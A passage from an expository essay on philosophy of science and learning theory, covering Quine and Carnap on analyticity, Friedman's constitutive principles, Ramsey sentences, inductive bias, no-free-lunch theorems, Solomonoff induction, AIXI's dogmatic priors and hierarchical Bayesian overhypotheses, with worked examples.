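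The fourth step covers both ordinary and very abstract statements. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees only wooden ones, will normally drop the belief, but she could keep it by deciding that she was hallucinating. Some people proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine sees no difference in principle between that proposal and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

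Quine agrees that deciding whether to talk about classes (collections treated as objects) means choosing a convenient scheme, provided that Carnap allows the same for scientific hypotheses in general. In Quine's view, the question whether there are centaurs seems more factual than the question whether there are classes only because people would revise their answer with fewer changes to their other beliefs. In *Carnap's internal and external questions*, Bird (2003) holds that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched, though he presents this as a minority view.

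### Does being revisable make all statements alike?

The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because people can be willing to revise every statement they accept and still use some of them to judge others. Football's governing bodies can rewrite the offside rule, but during a match the referee still uses it to decide whether a ball in the net is a goal. The technician's weekly correction to her balance is another example.

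Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, adds that Carnap had accepted the third and fourth steps long before Quine wrote. In 1934 Carnap already held that scientists test hypotheses together and may revise the rules of logic as well as the laws of physics. He claimed only that revising a rule of the language differs from revising a statement made in it. Quine's other complaint, that nobody had explained this difference, is therefore the more serious threat to Carnap, and Friedman accepts that Quine may be right about it.

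A holist can describe a difference of function without mentioning convention at all. Quine later softened his position and allowed that a cluster of statements has empirical content of its own if it is large enough to imply an observable effect. Here are three such clusters from Newtonian physics, leaving out the mathematics:

| Observable effect | Statements that together imply it |
|---|---|
| The orbit of a planet | Laws of motion, law of gravitation, mass of the sun, the planet's starting position and velocity |
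| The speed of a dropped stone after one second | Laws of motion, law of gravitation, mass and radius of the Earth, little air resistance |
| The speed of two carts after they collide and stick together | Laws of motion, masses and starting speeds of the carts, little friction |

For the carts, suppose a 1-kilogram cart rolls at 3 metres per second into a stationary 2-kilogram cart. They should roll on together at 1 metre per second. A physicist can check this without any view about how gravity varies with distance. In the table, the law of gravitation appears only alongside the laws of motion, which also appear without it. If the same is true of all the available tests, the laws of motion are functionally prior to the law of gravitation, but this does not require them to be immune to revision.

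An obvious objection is that the clusters depend on how the theory is written down. If we replaced the first two entries in the top row with the single statement that every planet accelerates towards the sun at $GM/r^2$, where $r$ is its distance from the sun, the laws of motion would seem to have disappeared.

### Acceleration relative to what?

Friedman's argument meets this objection because it concerns acceleration as well as force. A planet circling the sun at distance 1, in units where $GM = 1$, moves at speed 1 and accelerates towards the sun at a rate of 1, as the combined statement requires. Relative to an imaginary platform that turns with the planet, once per orbit, the planet stays where it is and its acceleration is 0. The statement is true in one frame of reference and false in the other, so we can't derive a prediction from it without specifying the frame.

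Every body in the universe accelerates under gravity, so no body can serve as the standard of rest. Newton measured accelerations relative to absolute space. Physicists now use any *inertial frame*, meaning a frame in which the laws of motion hold. For the solar system, a non-rotating frame centred on its centre of mass is a very good approximation. Friedman concludes that the law of gravitation would make no empirical sense without the laws of motion, because we would not know which accelerations it describes.

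This claim may be slightly too strong. Astronomers could use the distant stars to fix a frame and test the law of gravitation in it, at least approximately. But the rule about the stars would then replace the laws of motion in fixing the frame. The definition of a constitutive principle in the previous section allows for this, since it requires only that a theory need the principle or some substitute.

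Friedman also has a good historical reason to deny that being prior is only a matter of entrenchment. When Newton published his theory, the laws of motion were no better established than the law of gravitation, and the calculus was so controversial that he disguised his use of it behind traditional geometry. Neither the mathematics of curved spaces nor the equivalence principle was settled in physics when Einstein published his. If being prior only meant being hard to give up, these principles would not have been prior when the theories first appeared. *Friedman's Thesis* (2015) examines his account of both theories of gravitation and defends something close to it.

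### A web with a structure

The best reply on Quine's behalf accepts most of this. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that Friedman attacks a cruder holism than Quine's. Friedman treats Quine's "web of belief" as a long list of statements joined by "and", in which central statements differ from the rest only because people are reluctant to revise them. Carlson points out that people are also reluctant to revise reports of what they have observed, which Quine puts at the edge of the web, and he instead takes the central statements to be the ones that other statements rely on.

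One of his examples comes from mathematics. In the early twentieth century, a group of French mathematicians rejected choice principles, which allow one to select a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for doing so. Ernst Zermelo then pointed out that the proofs of some of their most important theorems appeared to rely on a principle of the kind they had rejected. They had to find other proofs, find another principle or give up the theorems.

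Carlson therefore separates what a statement relies on from what supports it. Anyone who accepts Newton's second law is committed to the calculus, since acceleration is a rate of change, but one can accept the calculus and reject the second law. But an observation that agrees with Newton's theory supports the calculus, the laws of motion and the law of gravitation together. Carlson counts this as an advantage because it explains why it is reasonable to believe the fundamental principles, whereas Carnap could say only that they are convenient.

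A small calculation shows where he and Friedman still disagree. Suppose a physicist gives the laws of motion and the law of gravitation a probability of 0.5 each, independently. She thinks a certain orbit is sure to occur if both are true, and has a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of the orbit is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. Once she has observed it, the probability of the laws of motion is

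$$\frac{0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1}{0.325} \approx 0.85,$$

and the law of gravitation ends up with the same probability. One depends on the other, but the orbit supports them equally, just as Carlson's view suggests.

Friedman could question where the 10% comes from. If the law of gravitation is true and the laws of motion are false, the chance of the orbit depends on what replaces the laws of motion. If she has a list of possible replacements, she can average over them, as with the distance of the stars, and the orbit is ordinary evidence about the laws of motion. Otherwise the 10% is a guess about theories nobody has thought of. So the two philosophers can agree about cases where a rival is available, but a principle that has no rivals yet is a harder case.

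### Putnam's framework principles

Hilary Putnam answered this case in "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962). He thought Quine was wrong to deny that there are any analytic statements, since "all bachelors are unmarried" is surely one. But he also thought that such statements are trivial, and that philosophers had mistakenly treated the basic principles of physics as statements of the same kind.

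Putnam's main example is the formula for kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is a body's mass and $v$ its speed. Before Einstein, one could have called this a definition. Relativity gives a different formula. For a body moving at 60% of the speed of light $c$, the old formula gives $0.18\,mc^2$ and the new one $0.25\,mc^2$. If the old formula had been a definition, Einstein would only have changed the meaning of "kinetic energy". Putnam thought it much more natural to say that physicists had found out something about kinetic energy. They could do so because energy appears in many laws, which together give the word its meaning, and they kept most of those laws.

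Putnam called the old formula, the second law of motion and the laws of Euclid's geometry *framework principles*. Observation alone can refute an ordinary generalization, such as the claim that leaves always turn in October, but it can count against a framework principle only when another theory is available. If an eighteenth-century surveyor had measured the angles of a triangle very carefully and found that they didn't add up to 180 degrees, she would have blamed her instruments or decided that light does not travel in straight lines, and rightly, because nobody had another theory of space. Once physicists had one, the same measurement could count against Euclid. Putnam later called this status *contextual apriority*, meaning that a principle is a priori relative to a particular body of knowledge.

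This helps with the missing parallax. Bessel's measurement refuted the belief that the stars were near, without any new theory of space or motion. That belief was therefore an auxiliary assumption rather than a framework principle.

Putnam's test may count too much as framework, though. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but they kept using his law of gravitation until Einstein replaced it. The test therefore seems to make the law a framework principle, whereas Friedman classes it as empirical. One could reply that astronomers had rivals to the law. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's rival only changes a number in Newton's theory, whereas a rival to Euclid's geometry required new mathematics. This distinction works well for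 geometry but less well for Newton's second law of motion, where a physicist could also change an exponent.

### Carnap's second attempt

Putnam and Friedman look at how scientists use a principle, whereas Carnap still wanted a purely logical way to divide a theory. He had found one by the late 1950s and later presented it in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966). He built it on an idea that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1929.

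Consider a tiny theory about an unobservable property $T$: heated things have $T$, and things with $T$ glow. "Heated" and "glows" are observational terms and $T$ is a theoretical one. In symbols, where $\forall x$ means "for every thing $x$", $\to$ means "if … then" and $\wedge$ means "and", the theory is

$$\forall x\,(\text{Heated}(x) \to T(x)) \;\wedge\; \forall x\,(T(x) \to \text{Glows}(x)).$$

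To form the *Ramsey sentence*, replace $T$ with a variable and say that some property fits:

$$\exists X\,\big[\forall x\,(\text{Heated}(x) \to X(x)) \;\wedge\; \forall x\,(X(x) \to \text{Glows}(x))\big].$$

This is equivalent to "heated things glow". If all heated things share some property, and everything with that property glows, then heated things glow. Conversely, if heated things glow, then being heated is such a property.

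The *Carnap sentence* is the claim that if any property plays this role, $T$ does, so if the Ramsey sentence is true, the original theory is too. The two sentences together are logically equivalent to the theory. Carnap took the Ramsey sentence to be the theory's factual part and the Carnap sentence to be its analytic part, which helps give "$T$" a meaning.

A world might contain three things: a heated stone that glows, an unheated lamp that glows, and an unheated brick that doesn't. There are 2³ = 8 ways to decide which of them have $T$. The Carnap sentence requires the stone to have it and the brick to lack it, but leaves the lamp open, so it allows two of the eight. If the heated stone did not glow, no property would play the role, and the Carnap sentence would allow all eight. At least one way of assigning $T$ always makes the sentence true, so it never rules out anything that people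 could observe.

The Carnap sentence answers Quine's demand for a definition of "analytic." It gives the term a precise meaning for any theory, provided that someone writes the theory out and specifies which of its terms are observational. It is also compatible with Quine's holism, because it is built from the whole theory.

Carnap's method separates the meaning of a theory's terms from its factual content, whereas Friedman was separating some of a theory's principles from others. If "force" and "mass" are the theoretical terms of Newton's theory, the Ramsey sentence is the claim that some pair of quantities satisfies the laws of motion and the law of gravitation together. The Carnap sentence is the claim that if any such pair exists, then force and mass are such a pair. Newton's second law by itself doesn't belong to either part.

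The analytic part can also change when someone adds an ordinary conjecture. Suppose a physicist adds to the tiny theory that squeezed things also have $T$. The new Ramsey sentence says that all heated things and all squeezed things glow. If she then squeezes a sponge and it stays dark, the new Ramsey sentence is false. The old Carnap sentence required a glowing heated stone to have $T$, but the new one therefore does not. She can drop the conjecture and return to the old theory, but while she held it, a guess about squeezed things was part of what gave "$T$" its meaning, which is close to what Quine had maintained.

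### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's theory of knowledge that applies equally to Ramsey sentences. Suppose that, according to a theory, a box contains exactly five hidden parts and each part pushes the next in a ring. "Pushes" is a theoretical term, so the Ramsey sentence requires only that there are five hidden parts and that *some* relation links them in a ring. Any five parts have such a relation, because we can list them in any order, pair each one with the next, and pair the last with the first. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever there are exactly five hidden parts, however they are related.

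In general, if the theoretical terms apply only to hidden things, a Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory's observable predictions are correct and the number of hidden things is right. Physicists seem to mean much more than that when they describe the inside of an atom.

Some philosophers reply that the Ramsey sentence should mention only natural relations, such as pushing or touching, and not arbitrary lists of pairs. This restriction restores some content to the sentence about the box, but makes no difference to the sentence about glowing things, because being heated is a natural property. The restriction also requires a distinction between natural and artificial relations, which Carnap can't get from logic or the observational vocabulary.

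Carnap could instead accept the result. He wanted to isolate what observation can test, and if observation can test nothing about the five parts except their number, the Ramsey sentence leaves out nothing that matters to him. But then a rival theory in which the five parts pull each other round in a ring, and which makes the same predictions, has an equivalent Ramsey sentence. Carnap would have to treat whether the parts push or pull as a question about language, though most people would have called it a question of fact.

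### More than one way to split a theory

John Winnie argued in "Theoretical Analyticity" (1970) that a theory can have more than one split of Carnap's kind. The tiny theory shows how. Here are two alternatives to its Carnap sentence:

- Heated things have $T$, and if heated things glow, then things with $T$ glow.
- Things with $T$ glow, and if heated things glow, then heated things have $T$.

Adding either sentence to "heated things glow" gives back the whole theory, and neither has observable consequences on its own. If a heated brick stays dark, the first can still be true, because everything might have $T$, and the second can still be true, because perhaps nothing does. So each has as good a claim as the Carnap sentence to be the analytic part. But "heated things have $T$" is true by convention if we choose the first, and not if we choose the second. We cannot adopt both conventions, because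 together they imply that heated things glow, which is a matter of fact.

One reply is to choose the weakest candidate. Any acceptable candidate must yield the theory when combined with the Ramsey sentence, so it must imply that if the Ramsey sentence is true, the theory is true. This conditional is the Carnap sentence, and every other candidate adds something to it.

A second reply gives a reason to prefer the weakest one. A mere convention should not lead to new predictions when it is combined with any other part of the theory. The first alternative violates this condition, because together with "things with $T$ glow", which predicts nothing by itself, it implies that heated things glow. The Carnap sentence always meets the condition. If the Ramsey sentence is true, one can choose what has $T$ so that the whole theory is true, and if the Ramsey sentence is false, the Carnap sentence is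 true whatever has $T$. Adding this condition makes the split unique.

Both replies identify the convention that would be most economical, but they don't show that the physicists who use the theory have adopted it. Perhaps these physicists treat heating as a test for $T$, in which case the first alternative describes them better. To find out, one would have to watch what they do when a heated brick fails to glow. Pap made the same point about chemists and melting points.

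### What the method needs

Even in its best form, Carnap's method requires an explicit theory and a list of its observational terms. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, provide neither. A very small network could predict whether a thing glows from an input of 1 if the thing is heated and 0 if it isn't. It might multiply the input by 2 and the result by 0.5. Another network might multiply by 4 and then by 0.25. Both output 1 for heated things and 0 for unheated ones.

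An engineer could call the intermediate number "$T$" and write one sentence for each multiplication, which would give her something very like the tiny theory. But those sentences would be her own description of the network, and someone else might describe it with a single sentence, "heated things glow". The two numbers give no basis for calling one multiplication a convention and the other a fact.

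She could at least declare the inputs and outputs observational. The Ramsey sentence of her description would then state the network's predictions, and whatever she had said about the steps in between would count as convention, although she probably wanted to understand those steps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg avoid this by fixing in advance the description of the world that they look for in a network, but they have to supply its vocabulary themselves.

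## Why no learner can do without assumptions

An engineer who finds no sentences in a network's weights might wonder whether the network assumes anything at all. There is a general argument that every learner does if it makes predictions about cases it has not observed:

1. Any finite set of data fits many rules, and these rules disagree about unobserved cases.
2. A learner that predicts an unobserved case favours some of these rules over others.
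3. The rules all fit the data equally well, so the data did not make the choice.
4. Something else therefore made it, and this is functionally prior to the prediction.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is less secure, because whatever made the choice might not be an assumption.

### Three switches and a lamp

Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp. If 1 stands for up and 0 for down, 110 means that A and B are up and C is down. There are eight settings, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which of them turn the lamp on. Someone tries five settings and finds that the lamp is off at 000, 001, 010 and 100, and on at 111.

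Three settings remain (011, 101 and 110), so 2³ = 8 rules fit what she has seen. The lamp may light when at least two switches are up, or only when all three are. At each remaining setting, four of the eight rules make the lamp light and four do not. If she began by giving all 256 rules the same probability, her probability that the lamp lights at 110 is still 1/2, as it was before she touched a switch. If she tries 110 and the lamp lights, four rules remain, and two of them make it light at 101. She can keep filling in the table, but she never learns anything about a setting she hasn't tried.

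An assumption changes this. In the table below, the learner gives equal probability to every rule that her assumption allows.

| Assumption | Rules that fit the five cases | Probability of light at 101 | The same, after the lamp lights at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 256 rules is special | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the number of switches that are up matters | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The lamp lights when particular switches are in particular positions, and the others don't matter | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |

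If only the number of switches that are up matters, seeing the lamp light at 110 proves that it will also light at 101. If it matters which switches are up, the same observation proves that the lamp will stay dark at 101, because the only remaining rule is that A and B must both be up. Without either assumption, the observation is not evidence either way.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument for inductive bias in "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations" (1980). The Candidate-Elimination algorithm, for example, keeps every hypothesis in its space that fits the examples. Riddle (1999) explains in lecture notes that it could generalize only because of an implicit assumption like the one in the last row of the table. The drawback of such an assumption, described in Utgoff and Mitchell's "Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning" (1982),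 is that a learner with a fixed language may be unable to express the right answer. If the lamp lights whenever at least two switches are up, a learner restricted to the last row can never discover this.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that expecting new cases to resemble old ones does not settle what to predict, so a learner must still choose an assumption. He called a thing *grue* if someone examines it before a certain time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald found to be green before $t$ is therefore also grue. If all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

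Examining more emeralds before $t$ doesn't help us choose between the two hypotheses, because both give a probability of 1 that each one is green. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of green is still at 99 to 1 after a million emeralds.

We cannot reject "grue" just because it mentions a time and "green" does not, since which word mentions a time depends on the vocabulary we start with. Goodman showed this by defining *bleen* in the same way as "grue" but with the colours exchanged. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not examined before $t$ and bleen", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that cosmologists can use a concept such as "within 30 milliseconds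 of the Big Bang" in good hypotheses, so a reference to time is not enough to disqualify a concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that people may extend to new cases from those they may not. Goodman based this distinction on a predicate's record of use in past predictions, which he called its "entrenchment". People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue". His answer describes what people do, but it is less clear why their habits should be a reliable guide to the color of emeralds.

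Even the list of 256 rules contains an assumption of this kind, because each rule gives the same result for the same setting at all times. If the lamp's wiring might change at time $t$, we could not use the five results to predict what the lamp will do at the same settings after $t$.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

Whatever a learner predicts for the three untried settings, one of the eight remaining rules makes all three predictions correct, three rules make two of them correct, three make one correct, and one makes them all wrong. Half of the predictions are correct on average across the eight rules.

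David Wolpert generalized this result in the 1990s. Let $F$ be the set of all functions from a finite set of inputs to two outputs, and let $\text{Err}(A,f)$ be the share of mistakes that learner $A$ can expect to make if $f$ is the true function. Then, for every learner $A$,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{Err}(A,f) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. The average weights each possible true function equally and counts mistakes only on inputs outside the training data. Wolpert's version covers more than two outputs if the measure of error meets certain conditions.

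*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates the theorem with cross-validation. A scientist holds back some of her data, tests several learning methods on them and uses the method that does best. A second scientist does the same but uses the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the two do equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct functions on which the second scientist wins, and that nobody would want to use her approach.

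Critics object that the average has nothing to do with the actual world. Giving every function the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as the lamp example showed. It is also an extreme assumption rather than a neutral one. With ten switches, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, of which 2⁵¹² ignore the tenth switch, so a learner that starts with equal probabilities gives a chance of only 1 in 2⁵¹², or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, that the tenth switch makes no difference.

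Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing in it. He adds that knowing the world is not uniform does not tell us which learner to use, because a departure from uniformity could favour any of them. Averaged over all ways of weighting the functions, the learners tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, answer that this raises the same problem again, since Wolpert gives no reason to treat all those weightings equally either. They conclude that he has not shown all learners to be equivalent.

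A claim much weaker than equivalence is enough to show that learners need assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend one that involves no average. They argue that for any learner that turns data into predictions by a fixed rule, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Hilary Putnam proved a result of this kind in 1963. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the method predicts. The method is always wrong about this sequence, but a second method that computes the first one's predictions and reverses them is always right.

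This shows that every learner needs some assumption, but not that all learners need the same one, such as David Hume's principle that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit the philosopher Elliott Sober with pointing out that Hume's argument confuses the two claims. The distinction matters for Kant's legacy because the argument above supports assumptions that vary from one learner to another and gives no reason to expect a permanent set that they all share.

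Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model. Bayes' rule, for example, gives no answer without a prior. With such a method, one can at least examine the explicit assumptions separately from the data and ask whether the method uses them well. It would be unfair to criticize Bayes' rule for failing in a world that the user's prior ruled out.

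### When a bias is not an assumption

The fourth step of the argument moves from a bias to something functionally prior. But a bias could be only a preference among hypotheses, which rules nothing out. Suppose a learner puts half of its prior probability on the 16 rules in which only the number of switches matters, and spreads the other half equally over all 256 rules. After the five trials, 2 of the 16 and 8 of the 256 remain. The first half of the probability has shrunk to 1/8 of its size and the second half to 1/32, so the first now has a share of 0.8. If the lamp then lights at 110, the learner's probability of light at 101 rises from 0.5 to

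$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

The preference makes the result at one setting evidence about another, as a strict assumption would. But evidence can override the preference. If the lamp is dark at 101, the probability of light at 011 returns to 0.5. The preference also doesn't affect how observations bear on a fully specified rule. Light at 110 refutes the rule that all three switches must be up, whatever the learner prefers. So the preference is functionally prior to predictions about untried settings, because all the evidence about those comes from other settings, but it is not functionally prior to the rules themselves.

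A bias might also be a tendency with no content that could be true or false, such as a network's tendency to settle on smooth curves because its training reaches them first. Gordon and desJardins distinguish limits on what a learner can represent from biases in how it searches. A program that tries the 256 rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits has this kind of search bias.

One way to state what such a learner assumes is to use the standard definition in Riddle (1998), where a learner's inductive bias is a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training examples, imply its classifications. This works for the Candidate-Elimination algorithm if it makes a prediction only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. It works less well for a learner that copies the result of the most similar setting it has tried. After seeing only that the lamp is off at 000, this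 learner predicts "off" at 110. After also seeing that the lamp is on at 111, it predicts "on" at 110, because the two settings differ by only one switch. Adding a premise to a deductive argument never removes a conclusion, so any assertions that implied "off" at 110 before would still imply it now, and they would have to imply "on" as well to match the learner.

We could instead use assertions about probabilities, and look for a Bayesian learner that makes the same predictions. This description might be useful, but it would be ours, like the sentences the engineer wrote for her two multiplications. We need experiments to find out whether a trained network's bias functions as an assumption.

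Finally, the learner may have acquired its bias from earlier data. If it has seen a hundred other lamps that all depended only on the number of switches, it has good reason to expect the same of this one. The assumption is still functionally prior here, and a learner can acquire quite general assumptions this way. But extrapolating from the old lamps to the new one requires another assumption, about how similar lamps are. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) describes chains of learners in which each inherits its starting beliefs from the one before, and applies the idea to science, culture and biological evolution. On this account, the first learner in the chain has to start with an arbitrary guess.

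### Solomonoff's starting point

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point that was supposed to be less arbitrary. His method considers every pattern that a computer program can produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. It requires a *universal Turing machine* $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, with each program written as a string of 0s and 1s. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ digits long receives the weight $2^{-|p|}$, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each digit. The prior probability of some data $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

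$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

To predict the next digit, one compares the probability of $x$ followed by 0 with that of $x$ followed by 1. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually print. The ideal calculation still has a great advantage over a short list of hypotheses, because it excludes no computable pattern.

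Whether this solves Goodman's problem depends on the machine that runs the programs, because a program's length varies from one machine to another. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program that prints "green" for ever is 10 digits shorter than the shortest one that prints "green" until $t$ and "blue" afterwards. The first program then receives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight. On a machine with built-in instructions for "grue" and "bleen" and none for "green" and "blue", the second program could be 10 digits shorter.

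The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ on machine $U$, known as the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $x$. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every $x$. The reason is that each machine can run the other's programs if someone puts a translator in front of them, and the translator has a fixed length. Solomonoff's method also makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, at most a fixed multiple of its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit by at most a constant.

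However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. If it is 1,000, two machines can disagree about the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Muhlstein shows that for any finite data, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, some choice of machine ranks the hypotheses in any desired order. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that this matters only for short sequences, and proposes lengthening them by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data.

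The emeralds show how both sides can be right. Before $t$, the two machines give opposite odds of 1,024 to 1 about the first emerald examined after $t$, and no number of green emeralds changes these odds. After $t$, a single emerald settles the question, so the machine with the wrong preference makes only one mistake. But for a record of any length, there is a machine that favours a change immediately after it. Adding scientific knowledge would help in practice, but the starting point would then depend on earlier learning.

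The difficulty would disappear if there were a natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. The attempt failed because the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. Accepting only machines with a short translator to and from some reference machine would still require someone to choose the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes. Wolpert accordingly treats Solomonoff's prior as one more assumption about which functions are likely, and sees no conflict between its successes and his theorem.

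### A prior that prevents its own correction

Leike and Hutter found that the choice of machine can do much more harm when the learner also acts. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which uses a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They showed that a "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow any computable plan, however poor, as long as the plan's expected reward does not fall too close to zero.

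The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior and adds one environment with a very large weight. This environment behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the plan, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the added environment has a probability of about 0.91, and the ordinary prior has the remaining 0.09. The agent can then expect a reward of at most 0.09 if it departs from the plan, even if it would get the maximum reward in every ordinary environment. If the plan has an expected reward of 0.1, the agent will follow it. Since both parts of the prior make the same predictions while it does so, nothing it observes changes their probabilities.

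In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, and following the plan gets only every third digit right. Tossing a coin would do better, but the agent keeps to the plan. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, even though, with the numbers above, a translator of at most four digits is enough for the bad machine to run the good machine's programs.

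In ordinary sequence prediction, a learner sees the next digit whether or not it predicted correctly, so the data can eventually correct a bad preference. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. The belief that departing from the plan leads to disaster is an ordinary hypothesis that one experiment could refute, but an agent that holds this belief will not run the experiment. The astronomer who discards every sighting that falls off her ellipse also prevents the evidence from correcting her belief, but she does so after making the observations.

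One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine one chooses. To achieve this, the agent must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

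## How framework assumptions can be learned from data

If a learner has seen a hundred lamps, and the state of each depended only on how many switches were up, the learner has some reason to expect the same of the next lamp. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives a mathematical account of how such an expectation can be learned from data. It begins with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

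### Bags of marbles

Suppose a stack contains many large bags of black and white marbles. A learner gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two assumptions about the stack. Under the first, every bag is one colour, with black and white equally likely. Under the second, every bag is half black and half white. She then draws four marbles from each of three bags. The first four are all black, the next four all white and the last four all black.

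Each of these results has a probability of 1/2 if every bag is one colour, and (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if every bag is half and half. Each result is therefore 8 times as likely under the first assumption, and the three results together are 8³ = 512 times as likely.

She now draws one black marble from a fourth bag. Both assumptions gave this a probability of 1/2, so the odds stay at 512 to 1. The probability that the next marble from the same bag is black is

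$$\frac{512}{513} \times 1 + \frac{1}{513} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.999.$$

The probability would have been only 0.75 if she had drawn that marble before opening any other bag, and it would have stayed at 0.5 if she had been certain that every bag was half and half. An assumption she learned from twelve other marbles now determines what a single marble is evidence for. As with the lamp, the assumption is functionally prior to her predictions about what she has not yet seen, though not to every claim about the bag.

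Kemp and colleagues call such an assumption an *overhypothesis*, which they define as abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses at a less abstract level. Their own learner allows for bags with any mixture of colours. A number $\alpha$ describes how uniform the bags tend to be, and $\beta$ is the average share of black marbles across the stack. If we know both numbers and have drawn one black marble from a bag, the probability that the next one is black is

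$$\frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}.$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, this gives:

| $\alpha$ | What the bags tend to be like | Probability that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Nearly all one colour | 0.99 |
| 1 | Anything from one colour to an even mixture | 0.75 |
| 100 | Close to half and half | 0.50 |

The learner has to infer $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After seeing ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, it draws a single black marble from a new bag and predicts that about 99% of that bag is black. Kemp and colleagues compare it with a learner that keeps $\alpha$ fixed at 1, which predicts 75% however many other bags it has seen.

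Adults seem to reason similarly. Nisbett and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese. They often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

Children also appear to acquire overhypotheses through experience. Smith and colleagues (2002) spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories, using two objects from each that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The researchers then showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three choices. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, although children don't normally show this preference so early. Kemp and colleagues'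 model learned the same preference from the same eight objects.

But the model does not fit another of Smith's results. Children who had the same training without the names could still sort the objects they had trained on, but they did not extend the preference for shape to new categories. The model predicts that names make no difference if the children know which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have known this. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses the same gap between remembering examples and learning the general pattern to test models that learn from sequences.

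### Frameworks that generate theories

*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (2010), by Henderson, the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman and colleagues, applies this mathematics to science. In the paper, a *framework theory* is a set of general principles that specify which particular theories are worth considering. A framework theory "generates" particular theories by providing a recipe for constructing them and making some more probable than others.

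*Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses Halley's comet to illustrate how data can support framework assumptions. In 1695 Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Newton's physics allowed a comet to follow a parabola or an ellipse, so there might have been three comets, each passing the sun once, or a single comet that kept coming back. Halley decided there was only one and predicted it would return in 1758. Its return supported both his hypothesis and the physics that had generated it.

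A *hierarchical Bayesian model* turns this into a calculation:

1. Each framework $T$ has a prior probability, $P(T)$.
2. Each framework gives a probability, $P(h \mid T)$, to every specific theory $h$ that it generates.
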